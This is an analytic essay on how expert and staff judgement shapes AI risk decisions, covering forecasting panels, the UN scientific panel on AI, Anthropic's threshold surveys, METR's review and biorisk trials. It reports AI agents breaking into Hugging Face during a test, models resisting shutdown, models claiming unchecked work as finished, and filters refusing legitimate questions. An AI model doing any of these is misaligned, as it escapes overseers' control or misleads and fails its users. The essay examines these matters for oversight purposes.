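The experts' overall estimate was higher, but the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for specific routes to disaster, such as an escape from a laboratory or an attack with a biological weapon. Williams and the institute suggest that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to these routes, or that the experts were thinking of routes the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. Either way, the experts' higher overall estimate does not seem to come from knowing more about how often pathogens escape from laboratories.

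In a follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues tested whether longer discussion would narrow the disagreement. They brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and discussion. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' median had barely moved, from 0.10% to 0.12%.

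The researchers also looked for cruxes, questions about the near future whose answers would bring the two groups closer to agreement. One of the best was whether outside evaluators would report by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By the participants' own estimates, learning the answer was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

Disagreements about the next few years therefore explained little of the dispute. The groups disagreed more about how quickly powerful AI would transform the world and how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of very bad AI-related outcomes within 1,000 years was 30%, not far below the worried group's 40%. The researchers had deliberately recruited people with opposing views, and people with moderate views might have changed their estimates more. Still,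 the study offers little evidence that discussion will make up for an unbalanced choice of panel members.

### People who don't answer, and people who share a funder

Respondents to large surveys aren't hand-picked like members of a panel, but they still choose whether to answer. The 2,778 AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues were about 15% of those contacted. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more.

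The 38% describes only the 15% of invited researchers who answered. If none of the others held this view, the true share would be about 6%, and if all of them did, it would be about 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but if non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to hold it, the share would be about 22%. Grace and colleagues tried to limit the problem by revealing little about the content in advance and paying respondents, so that people would be less likely to take part because they were worried about AI. This was sensible, and the busiest researchers may have stayed away whatever they believed. But inviting more researchers would not solve the problem if 85% of them still did not answer.

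Specialists in AI safety are few and often know one another. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described in a 2024 article how a small number of philanthropic funders connected to effective altruism helped build the field, as did online forums, career advice and prize competitions. They argue that people and ideas circulate within this community without much outside scrutiny. If they are right, the opinions of a panel of safety researchers from ten organisations may be less independent than the list of affiliations suggests. Open Philanthropy, the largest of these funders, has also given grants to AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute, which both study expert opinion.

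People in the field have made similar criticisms and tried to act on them. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said in a 2020 interview that the classic arguments for catastrophic AI risk had received surprisingly little scrutiny given their influence. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on AI risk, though it still chose the winners itself.

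Another reply is that outsiders may disagree because they don't know the arguments. Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The experts who hadn't heard of the idea can hardly have considered and rejected it. But knowledge and belief are as hard to separate here as they were with the chiropractors.

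Researchers outside AI safety don't have neutral funding either. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of developing countries, notes that industry pays for much of AI research and has skewed it towards commercial uses. An organiser who replaced philanthropically funded experts with industry-funded ones would swap one set of shared assumptions for another. A mixed panel would be better, though somebody would still have to choose the mix.

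### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set the membership rules for the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may come from the same country or employer, and none may be UN staff. The Secretary-General had to consider expertise, a range of disciplines, gender, geography and countries' levels of technological development. None of these criteria concerns what candidates think about AI risk. Geographical balance may bring in different views indirectly, as the British and American heart panels suggest, but the rules don't ensure it.

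An open call in autumn 2025 drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations. António Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that two UN agencies and the UN's digital office then reviewed the candidates. He recommended 40 people, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026.

The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's experts by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the US called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine, which abstained, supported the idea of a panel but was concerned about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

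The UN panel's members elected two co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Bengio also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, so its conclusions and the panel's are not fully independent. The "evidence dilemma" from that report also appears in the panel's first report. An official who treated the two documents as separate confirmations would count some of the same judgement twice.

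The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published that first report in July as a preliminary assessment. The report describes the panel's mandate as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreement. Its disclaimer calls the contents "a broad consensus among its members" and says no member is expected to endorse every point. The disclaimer allows for disagreement but doesn't specify what the members disagreed about.

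Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticise this for obscuring differences that the panel should have made clear. They slightly misquote the disclaimer as saying that no member endorses every point, but the error doesn't affect their criticism. They ask the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, explain how it handles minority positions, and present competing views with the evidence for each.

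Panel members can also easily agree on a definition without noticing that it favours one answer to a disputed question, such as who is responsible for AI. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares the forty-member panel's definition of AI with earlier official ones. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives". The UN panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", and its definition mentions neither people nor where the objectives come from. Salvaggio thinks this draws attention away from the developers.

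In September the panel did report a disagreement, in its first thematic brief, which concerned an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own, broke into the online platform Hugging Face during a test. The brief says that some experts consider human extinction or marginalisation plausible, that others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate of the likelihood exists. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects that this presumed neutrality still serves to justify concern about the models, when the companies' legal liability would be reason enough to act.

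Their argument about liability is a policy preference, and a panel with a scientific mandate can reasonably report a scientific dispute. But the brief's sentence could describe an evenly split panel or one with a single dissenter. The members could instead rate contested statements anonymously, as doctors do under the RAND/UCLA method, and publish all 40 ratings.

### The dispute over its independence

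Tucker and colleagues also object to how little the panel disclosed about its funding and its members' interests. The July report named its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money originally came from technology. It did not give the amounts, the conditions or the members' individual declarations of interest. The critics stress that this is not evidence of capture. They also point out that the report's emphasis on advanced AI and catastrophic risk resembles the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members, and that readers cannot tell whether the panel chose this emphasis because of the evidence or because of who its members were.

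The critics disclose their own connections. Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and the critics' laboratory has grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation.

The UN's replies cover part of the criticism. The UN states that members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and that the findings don't need UN approval. This answers the worry that governments might edit the conclusions, as they do when they approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line. Guterres told the members, in a speech the UN published, that conflict-of-interest safeguards would help keep their advice impartial. Neither reply gives outsiders a way to check members' interests, because the UN General Assembly required members to disclose them but did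 not require the UN to publish them, though it said that donations should be public.

The journalist Nafeez Ahmed made a more serious allegation in September. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (2026), he wrote that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN has acknowledged conflicts. Both are the newspaper's claims about its own investigation and need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them. Even if the ties exist, they would not show that a donor had influenced a finding. The UN could easily publish the amounts and conditions of any funding, which would allow others to check.

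### Inside knowledge and conflicts of interest

Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*, a Slovak news agency report, names two of them, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. Excluding such people would remove an obvious conflict of interest but could also leave the panel without anyone who has seen how a leading company trains and tests its models.

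The brief on the Hugging Face incident shows why that matters. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, the brief describes about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Nobody could have counted these without access to records from inside the system. Guterres responded by encouraging experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel.

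A panel member's employer is also an unreliable guide to their opinions. In The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, Barral, who works at Google DeepMind, says that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa, who has no such job, made much the same complaint at the same event, which makes Barral's job a weaker explanation for her view. Bengio, who is known for his warnings about AI, also asked for a calmer discussion that covers both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks.

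The IPCC's experience suggests that having a committee check for conflicts of interest in private may not be enough. National Herald's *IPCC authors linked to Saudi Aramco, fossil fuel interests* reports on a Guardian investigation of the 223 lead authors in the working group on reducing emissions, which identified 20 cases of strong concern. These included employees of the oil company Saudi Aramco. One of these employees is among the 14 lead authors for the chapter on energy systems, and the IPCC lists him under a university where he holds an honorary post. In March 2026 the IPCC's committee had reported no conflicts of interest among the selected authors. It may have used a narrower definition than the journalists did, but outsiders cannot tell because the declarations are confidential.

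A panel can hear from company staff and still be independent of them. Staff could present evidence, answer questions and correct technical mistakes, then leave before the vote. The UN panel's rules already let it consult outside experts informally. The main drawback is that witnesses choose what to reveal, whereas a company employee serving on the panel might speak up when the other members are about to misread a test result.

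If insiders do vote, the panel can publish its result with and without them. Suppose nine members rate a proposed audit rule from 1 to 9 and give it 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8. The median is 6, which a RAND/UCLA panel would call uncertain. If the 3 and one of the 4s came from employees of companies that would be audited, the median without them is 7, which the panel would call appropriate. The employees may be right that the audit would not work, and the panel should ask for their reasons. But an official who sees only the 6 would not know that the result depended on two people whose employers would be audited.

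Four votes out of 40 would seldom move a median that far. Those four members could have more influence on drafting, because the UN panel can set up working groups. One employee in a group of five may write the paragraph that the other 35 members later approve.

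## How AI companies have used staff judgement to set safeguards

Employees of technology companies are a small minority on the UN panel, but inside their own companies they themselves judge how dangerous a new model is, and their judgement determines which safeguards it gets.

### From a threshold to a safeguard

When staff judge that a model has reached a capability threshold, its developer must protect it better. Until early 2026, one threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company worries that such a model could speed up AI development so much that nobody could assess the risks in time.

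A system card is the report that a developer publishes on a model's tests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model that crosses the AI R&D-4 threshold needs two safeguards. The first is the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard, which protects the model against theft. The second is a written case that identifies the most pressing risks from a model with goals its developer did not intend, and explains how the company has reduced them to an acceptable level.

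Specialist teams tested Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and wrote a report that another internal team criticised. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, then made the decision. Anthropic consulted outside experts on the results, but they had no vote.

Other developers have similar arrangements. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide, with oversight from a committee of the board. Google DeepMind's framework from the same year leaves the review to internal councils. In all three cases, the company that wants to release a model also decides whether it is too dangerous to release without more safeguards.

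### The survey on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used to settle the AI R&D-4 question mainly with automated tests. If a model failed at short research tasks, it clearly could not do a researcher's whole job. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 was passing most of these tests. One test was to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic had estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert 40 hours, and Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold (software that gives a model tools and organises its work). Passing these tests is much less informative than failing them, because a model can do well on short, clearly defined tasks and still be unable to manage a vague project for a month.

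Anthropic therefore relied primarily on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether, with three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools, the model was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so Anthropic deliberately included people from general research and maintenance roles in this one. It acknowledged the drawback that people who use a model less also know less about what it can do.

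Eleven people answered that the model was unlikely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, three that it was likely, and two that it already could. Anthropic then contacted the five who had answered "likely" or "already". It had reason to, since several of them had given other answers that didn't fit with this one, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It published the result that none of the 16 believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct count was fifteen "unlikely" and one missing.

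Anthropic had not decided in advance how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold, but it expected a model at that level to receive many, from most or all parts of the company. Five positive answers out of 16 might therefore not have changed the decision. This approach kept a few stray answers from settling the decision, but it also let the Responsible Scaling Officer choose how to interpret the result after seeing it.

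The comments were arguably more useful than the votes, because people outside the company can compare them with their own experience of the model. Staff wrote that the model struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of large codebases. Some also thought it had enough "raw power" for the job, and had seen it finish a week's work in less than a day with some human help.

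Anthropic called the case for ruling out AI R&D-4 "more tenuous than for any previous model". But even a completely mistaken survey would have made little difference to the two safeguards that AI R&D-4 called for, because both were in place or on the way. Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 security. When Anthropic released the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had also promised to write the case on unintended goals for every more capable frontier model, so that compliance would not depend on subjective judgements like those in the survey.

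### METR's review

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 cited the survey as the main evidence that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, examined this use of the survey in a review of the report. It published two versions of the review in May, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make, and asked readers to use the first.

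METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) contains the full list of objections. METR graded each one as minor, significant or critical, where critical meant severe enough to make METR reject the report's conclusion. It found no critical objections.

The most serious objection to the survey is that its lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", was too broad. People who put the chance at 1% or at 45% would both have chosen it, so fifteen such answers can't show that the risk is very low. METR rated this problem significant and suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people write any percentage.

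By comparison, METR considered the small sample a minor issue. If the fifteen respondents had been a random sample of technical staff, up to 18% of their colleagues could still have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level. But even if Anthropic had asked 1,500 people and they had all ticked the same box, the chance could still have been anywhere below 50%. A larger sample also would not remove mistakes that colleagues share.

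METR also doubted, based on its own trial with software developers, that people can judge how AI affects their own work. It was especially sceptical that they could judge how much a model they had hardly used could improve with better tools. It rated this concern significant too, and recommended that Anthropic report what access participants had to the model and for how long.

The survey's wording could also have influenced the answers. Staff saw the title "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and read in the opening line that their answers were a main input on whether the next safety level applied. The key question was in a table whose label referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this might anchor people towards understating what the model could do. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect. METR called the wording a minor issue and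 did not think it wrong to mention the survey's purpose.

METR's other minor objection was that Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers. This can bias the count even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose four of 16 people believe replacement is likely and 12 believe it is unlikely, but a quarter of each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. The first count is six "likely" and ten "unlikely". If the organiser talks only to the six, three of them correct their answers and the final count is three. The true number is four, but the person who ticked "unlikely" by mistake is never asked about it. Checking all 16, or a random few from each side, would avoid this bias. Anthropic reported no such check on the 11 people who had answered "unlikely".

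In this case METR had no reason to think the conversations strongly pressured the five employees, but it had seen only summaries of those conversations.

In its original review, METR treated the missing answer as a significant issue because Anthropic had presented it as a negative answer. METR dropped the objection from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

Two other significant objections would apply even to a perfect survey. First, a model could dramatically speed up AI research without completely replacing anyone, for instance if it ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. Second, Anthropic assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields such as weapons research. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

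Despite all this, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the model having been used for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. With only the evidence in the Risk Report, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic's unpublished material, including examples of the model's mistakes, also suggested lower risk, but METR still needed outside evidence to be convinced.

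Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but the evidence from months of public use came after the release, so it could not have justified that conclusion in February.

### The company's control over its reviewer

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that let Anthropic remove sensitive information from the review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way. Otherwise, a company could block an unfavourable review without anyone knowing it existed. Still, a reviewer who knows the company can veto publication has a reason to soften the review, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

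METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a separate assessment covering several companies, had better terms because the participating companies had no right to approve the industry-wide publication.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who can appoint members of the company's board, can also request an external review of a Risk Report. The blogger thezvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, and thought it should next time.

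### The declining weight of the survey

Anthropic ran another survey for its next and much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model gives the answers of 18 staff. The table compares them with the first answers about Opus 4.6, before any follow-up:

| Could the model replace an entry-level researcher? | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Already | 2 | 1 |
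| Likely, or an even chance, with three months' work | 3 | 4 |
| Remaining answers | 11 | 13 |
| Total | 16 | 18 |

The share of worrying first answers was 31% for Opus 4.6 and 28% for Mythos Preview. The published headline for Opus 4.6 was none out of 16, and comparing that with five out of 18 for Mythos Preview would show a sharp rise that the first answers don't support. But the similar shares don't establish that the two models were equally capable, since Anthropic's other evidence pointed to a large jump. More likely, the survey was too small and too crudely designed to detect the difference.

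This time Anthropic did not follow up. It suspected that following up would have lowered the numbers, as it did for Opus 4.6. METR had sent Anthropic a draft list of its objections two weeks before the card came out, but that may be unrelated to the change.

The threshold had also changed. In version 3 of the policy, adopted in February 2026, it was no longer defined in terms of one entry-level researcher. Under the wording that applied in April, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. So even if the single "yes" among the 18 answers was correct, it no longer meant that the model had crossed the threshold.

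Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview fell short mainly because, in the company's daily experience, the model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The company described this as a qualitative judgement by the Responsible Scaling Officer, based on conversations with employees and observation of their work, and admitted that the basis was hard to make clear to others. METR could find the survey's obvious faults because it had the questions and the counts, whereas an executive's overall impression gives a reviewer much less to check.

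Anthropic also used staff judgement to explain why its models were improving faster. On an index that combines many benchmarks, their recent rate of improvement was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where the analyst places the break in the trend. After interviewing the people responsible, Anthropic attributed the acceleration to human research. It called the interviews its most direct evidence and also the evidence it could least substantiate in public. The researchers may well know who did the work, but they also have an incentive to take credit for it.

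In another question, staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argued that this would less than double the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. If progress grows as a constant power of productivity, then

pace of progress = (productivity gain)ᵉ

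and a gain of about 40 times that doubles the pace implies an exponent e of about 0.19. A fourfold gain then speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.3. With an exponent of 0.5, the same fourfold gain would exactly double it. The conclusion therefore depends on an estimate of e as well as on the employees' estimates of their own productivity, which METR had already given reasons to distrust.

Anthropic also investigated early reports from staff that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than, or different from, what people had first thought. As with the Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic focused its checks on claims that the model was powerful, a selection bias it acknowledged.

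By June the survey was no longer part of the main argument. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, summarises its reasoning as resting on daily use, the benchmark trend and unpublished measures of how much AI speeds up the company's research. To support the judgement about daily use, Anthropic drew examples of failures from 886 uses of the model. In 41 cases the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't.

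These examples are better evidence than a vote, because readers can judge how serious each mistake was. But the counts do not show how often a human researcher would have made similar mistakes on the same tasks. Anthropic could measure this by giving a sample of the tasks to new employees and having someone grade both sets of work without knowing who did which.

Judgements about one model can also carry over to others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concluded that the model was no more advanced than the company's best existing model, so the company did not need to make a new decision on its research threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 made a similar comparison with Fable 5 in July. This is a sensible way to save work, but if the judgement about the stronger model was wrong, the mistake may carry over to every weaker model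 assessed by comparison with it.

In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. METR's outside testing was again consistent with the company's assessment of the new models.

### Safeguards under doubt

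When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had neither established nor ruled out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards anyway, including filters against dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft.

In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological capability, the level at which its policy requires extra safeguards before release, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, it took the same approach to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it released with a High rating in that field.

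A default like this decides which mistakes a biased judgement will cause. Suppose a company applies safeguards only if its staff put the chance that a model has crossed the threshold at 50% or more. Another applies them unless its staff put the chance below 5%. The table gives the models that each company would treat wrongly if its staff's estimates were half or twice what the evidence supports:

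| Bias in the estimates | Safeguards required at 50% | Safeguards required at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Half the correct figure | Models at 50% to 100% go without | Models at 5% to 10% go without |
| Twice the correct figure | Models at 25% to 50% get them unnecessarily | Models at 2.5% to 5% get them unnecessarily |

If staff tend to play down danger, perhaps because they want their model released, the 50% rule lets through models that have probably crossed the threshold, which the 5% rule would stop. The Opus 4.6 survey could not have supported a 5% rule, even with honest answers, because its lowest option covered everything up to 50%.

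Where the line should be depends on costs. If safeguards cost C, and would prevent harm worth L if the model has in fact crossed the threshold, they are worth having when the probability p satisfies

p × L > C

or p > C/L. If the harm prevented is 20 times the cost, the line is at 5%. If it is only twice the cost, the line is at 50%, and a company that applied safeguards at 5% would be wasting money and inconveniencing its users.

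Anthropic used both defaults when it assessed biological risk in June 2026. It classified Mythos 5 as over the threshold for help with known weapons unless there was compelling evidence to the contrary. It judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for help with new kinds of weapon, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

The evidence on whether the model could help people create new weapons was mixed. In one exercise, biologists used the model to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Teams of generalists did better overall than teams that included specialists in plant disease, which suggests that the model could sometimes substitute for rare expertise. But it seldom produced new ideas, and it carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic also gave less weight to impressive test results because, in its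 experience, AI does worse in real work than in tests. That may be true, but it is a staff judgement that lowers the estimated danger, and nobody will run a trial of a new weapon to check it.

The wording of this threshold had also been disputed. In April, Anthropic admitted that on a literal reading of its policy, many models already gave "significant help" to the people it was worried about, and said it would probably revise the text. By June, a model crossed the threshold only if it could substitute for scarce expertise. Anthropic presented this kind of change as a clarification of what it had always meant, and a threshold that every useful model crosses is certainly useless. But if the same people interpret the threshold, revise it and decide whether a model has crossed it, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision clarifies the threshold or weakens it.

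### The cost of over-caution

Precaution took little extra work for Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had already built the security and only had to write a report. Filters on a widely used model are a greater burden, mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a model receives a million legitimate biology questions and 100 malicious ones, and a filter blocks 1% of the legitimate questions and 95% of the malicious ones (all invented figures). The filter would block 10,000 legitimate questions, some perhaps from people working on vaccines, to stop 95 malicious ones.

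Anthropic accepted that some harmless requests would be blocked when it released Fable 5 with new filters on advanced biology, cybersecurity and some AI research. To launch sooner, it prioritised catching dangerous requests over letting harmless ones through, and promised to make the filters more precise later. In its apps, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers blocked questions, so users get a worse answer instead of none. Businesses that connect to the model directly get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic also began a programme to give vetted biologists access to the unfiltered model, so those who qualify should have fewer harmless requests blocked.

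A company that is cautious about one threshold may also know less than it should about how near a model is to the next, where the safeguards may not exist yet. Anthropic's policy, for example, allows it to publish less analysis of whether a model has crossed a threshold once the safeguards for that threshold are in place, because the answer no longer affects much.

Staff can also go further than their policy requires. Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, and no formal test result obliged the company to withhold Mythos Preview. It still kept the model from general release, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to selected partners, who used the model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Everyone else went without a model that Anthropic considered far better than its predecessors at research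 and programming.

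## Expert predictions compared with trials and later results

Nobody can find out how much harm Anthropic prevented by withholding Mythos Preview, but researchers can check some of the beliefs behind such decisions by asking people to predict the result of a test or trial and comparing their predictions with the result. The fullest record is in biology, where researchers have collected forecasts of an epidemic, what safeguards would achieve, and how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory.

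### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research. The institute asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

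The institute then asked how this figure would change if language models had shown particular abilities by early 2026. The experts' median rose to 1.5% if models had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of fixing problems in laboratory experiments. Several other abilities had a similar effect, and the generalists gave similar answers.

Anyone who holds both of these views must also think the ability is unlikely to arrive so soon. If q is the probability that models have it by early 2026, then

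0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × (risk if they don't have it)

The last term cannot be negative, so q can be at most 0.3/1.5, or 20%. Consistent with this, the median respondent expected models to match the best team only after 2030, according to the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

The experts' predictions were wrong by more than five years. The institute and SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that individual virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, compared with 43.8% for o3.

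The experts also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk. Their median estimate rose to 1.25% when they assumed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% when they added two safeguards: AI companies would keep their leading models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safety training), and the law would require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The two safeguards also brought the estimated risk close to the baseline when the experts assumed that AI had enabled only 10% of non-experts to make the virus.

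Going by these medians, the safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added to the annual risk, or about nine tenths. Since the epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, this reduction would save at least 850 lives a year on average, which an official could compare with the cost of screening DNA orders. But the estimate is a difference between two medians, so it may not match any one expert's view, and it assumes that half of all beginners can make influenza.

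### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

A model can score well on a virology test without being much use to someone with no laboratory experience. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a randomized controlled trial of this question. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading language models, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

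The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had safety training but no protocols, and had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was completing three core tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use as a tool. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

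Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. With a success rate of 6.6% without AI, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 12.3%.

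Other results tentatively suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the others. Hong and colleagues also combined all five of the trial's tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

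The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, errors that beginners would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by contrast, reports that people with limited training in biology performed at or above expert level on computer-based tasks when they had language models. The two results are compatible because computer-based tasks don't test physical lab skills, such as keeping a cell culture free of contamination.

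The trial is also getting old, since its models dated from mid-2025 and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the end. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. They also left out some of an attacker's work, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so the participants' tasks were in some ways easier than a real attacker's.

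### What the forecasters had expected

Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the median predictions for completing all three core tasks. The last column divides the second figure by the first:

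| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Every group overestimated the success rate with AI. The trial's low power makes it hard to compare the two groups of participants, but four successes out of 77 is still good evidence about that rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 13%, so even the superforecasters' 16% was too high for participants like these.

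The superforecasters' predictions were closest on both success rates. The virologists' predictions were furthest away, although they knew the work best. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but with 17 virologists the difference could also be due to chance. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in any of the comparisons they tested between groups.

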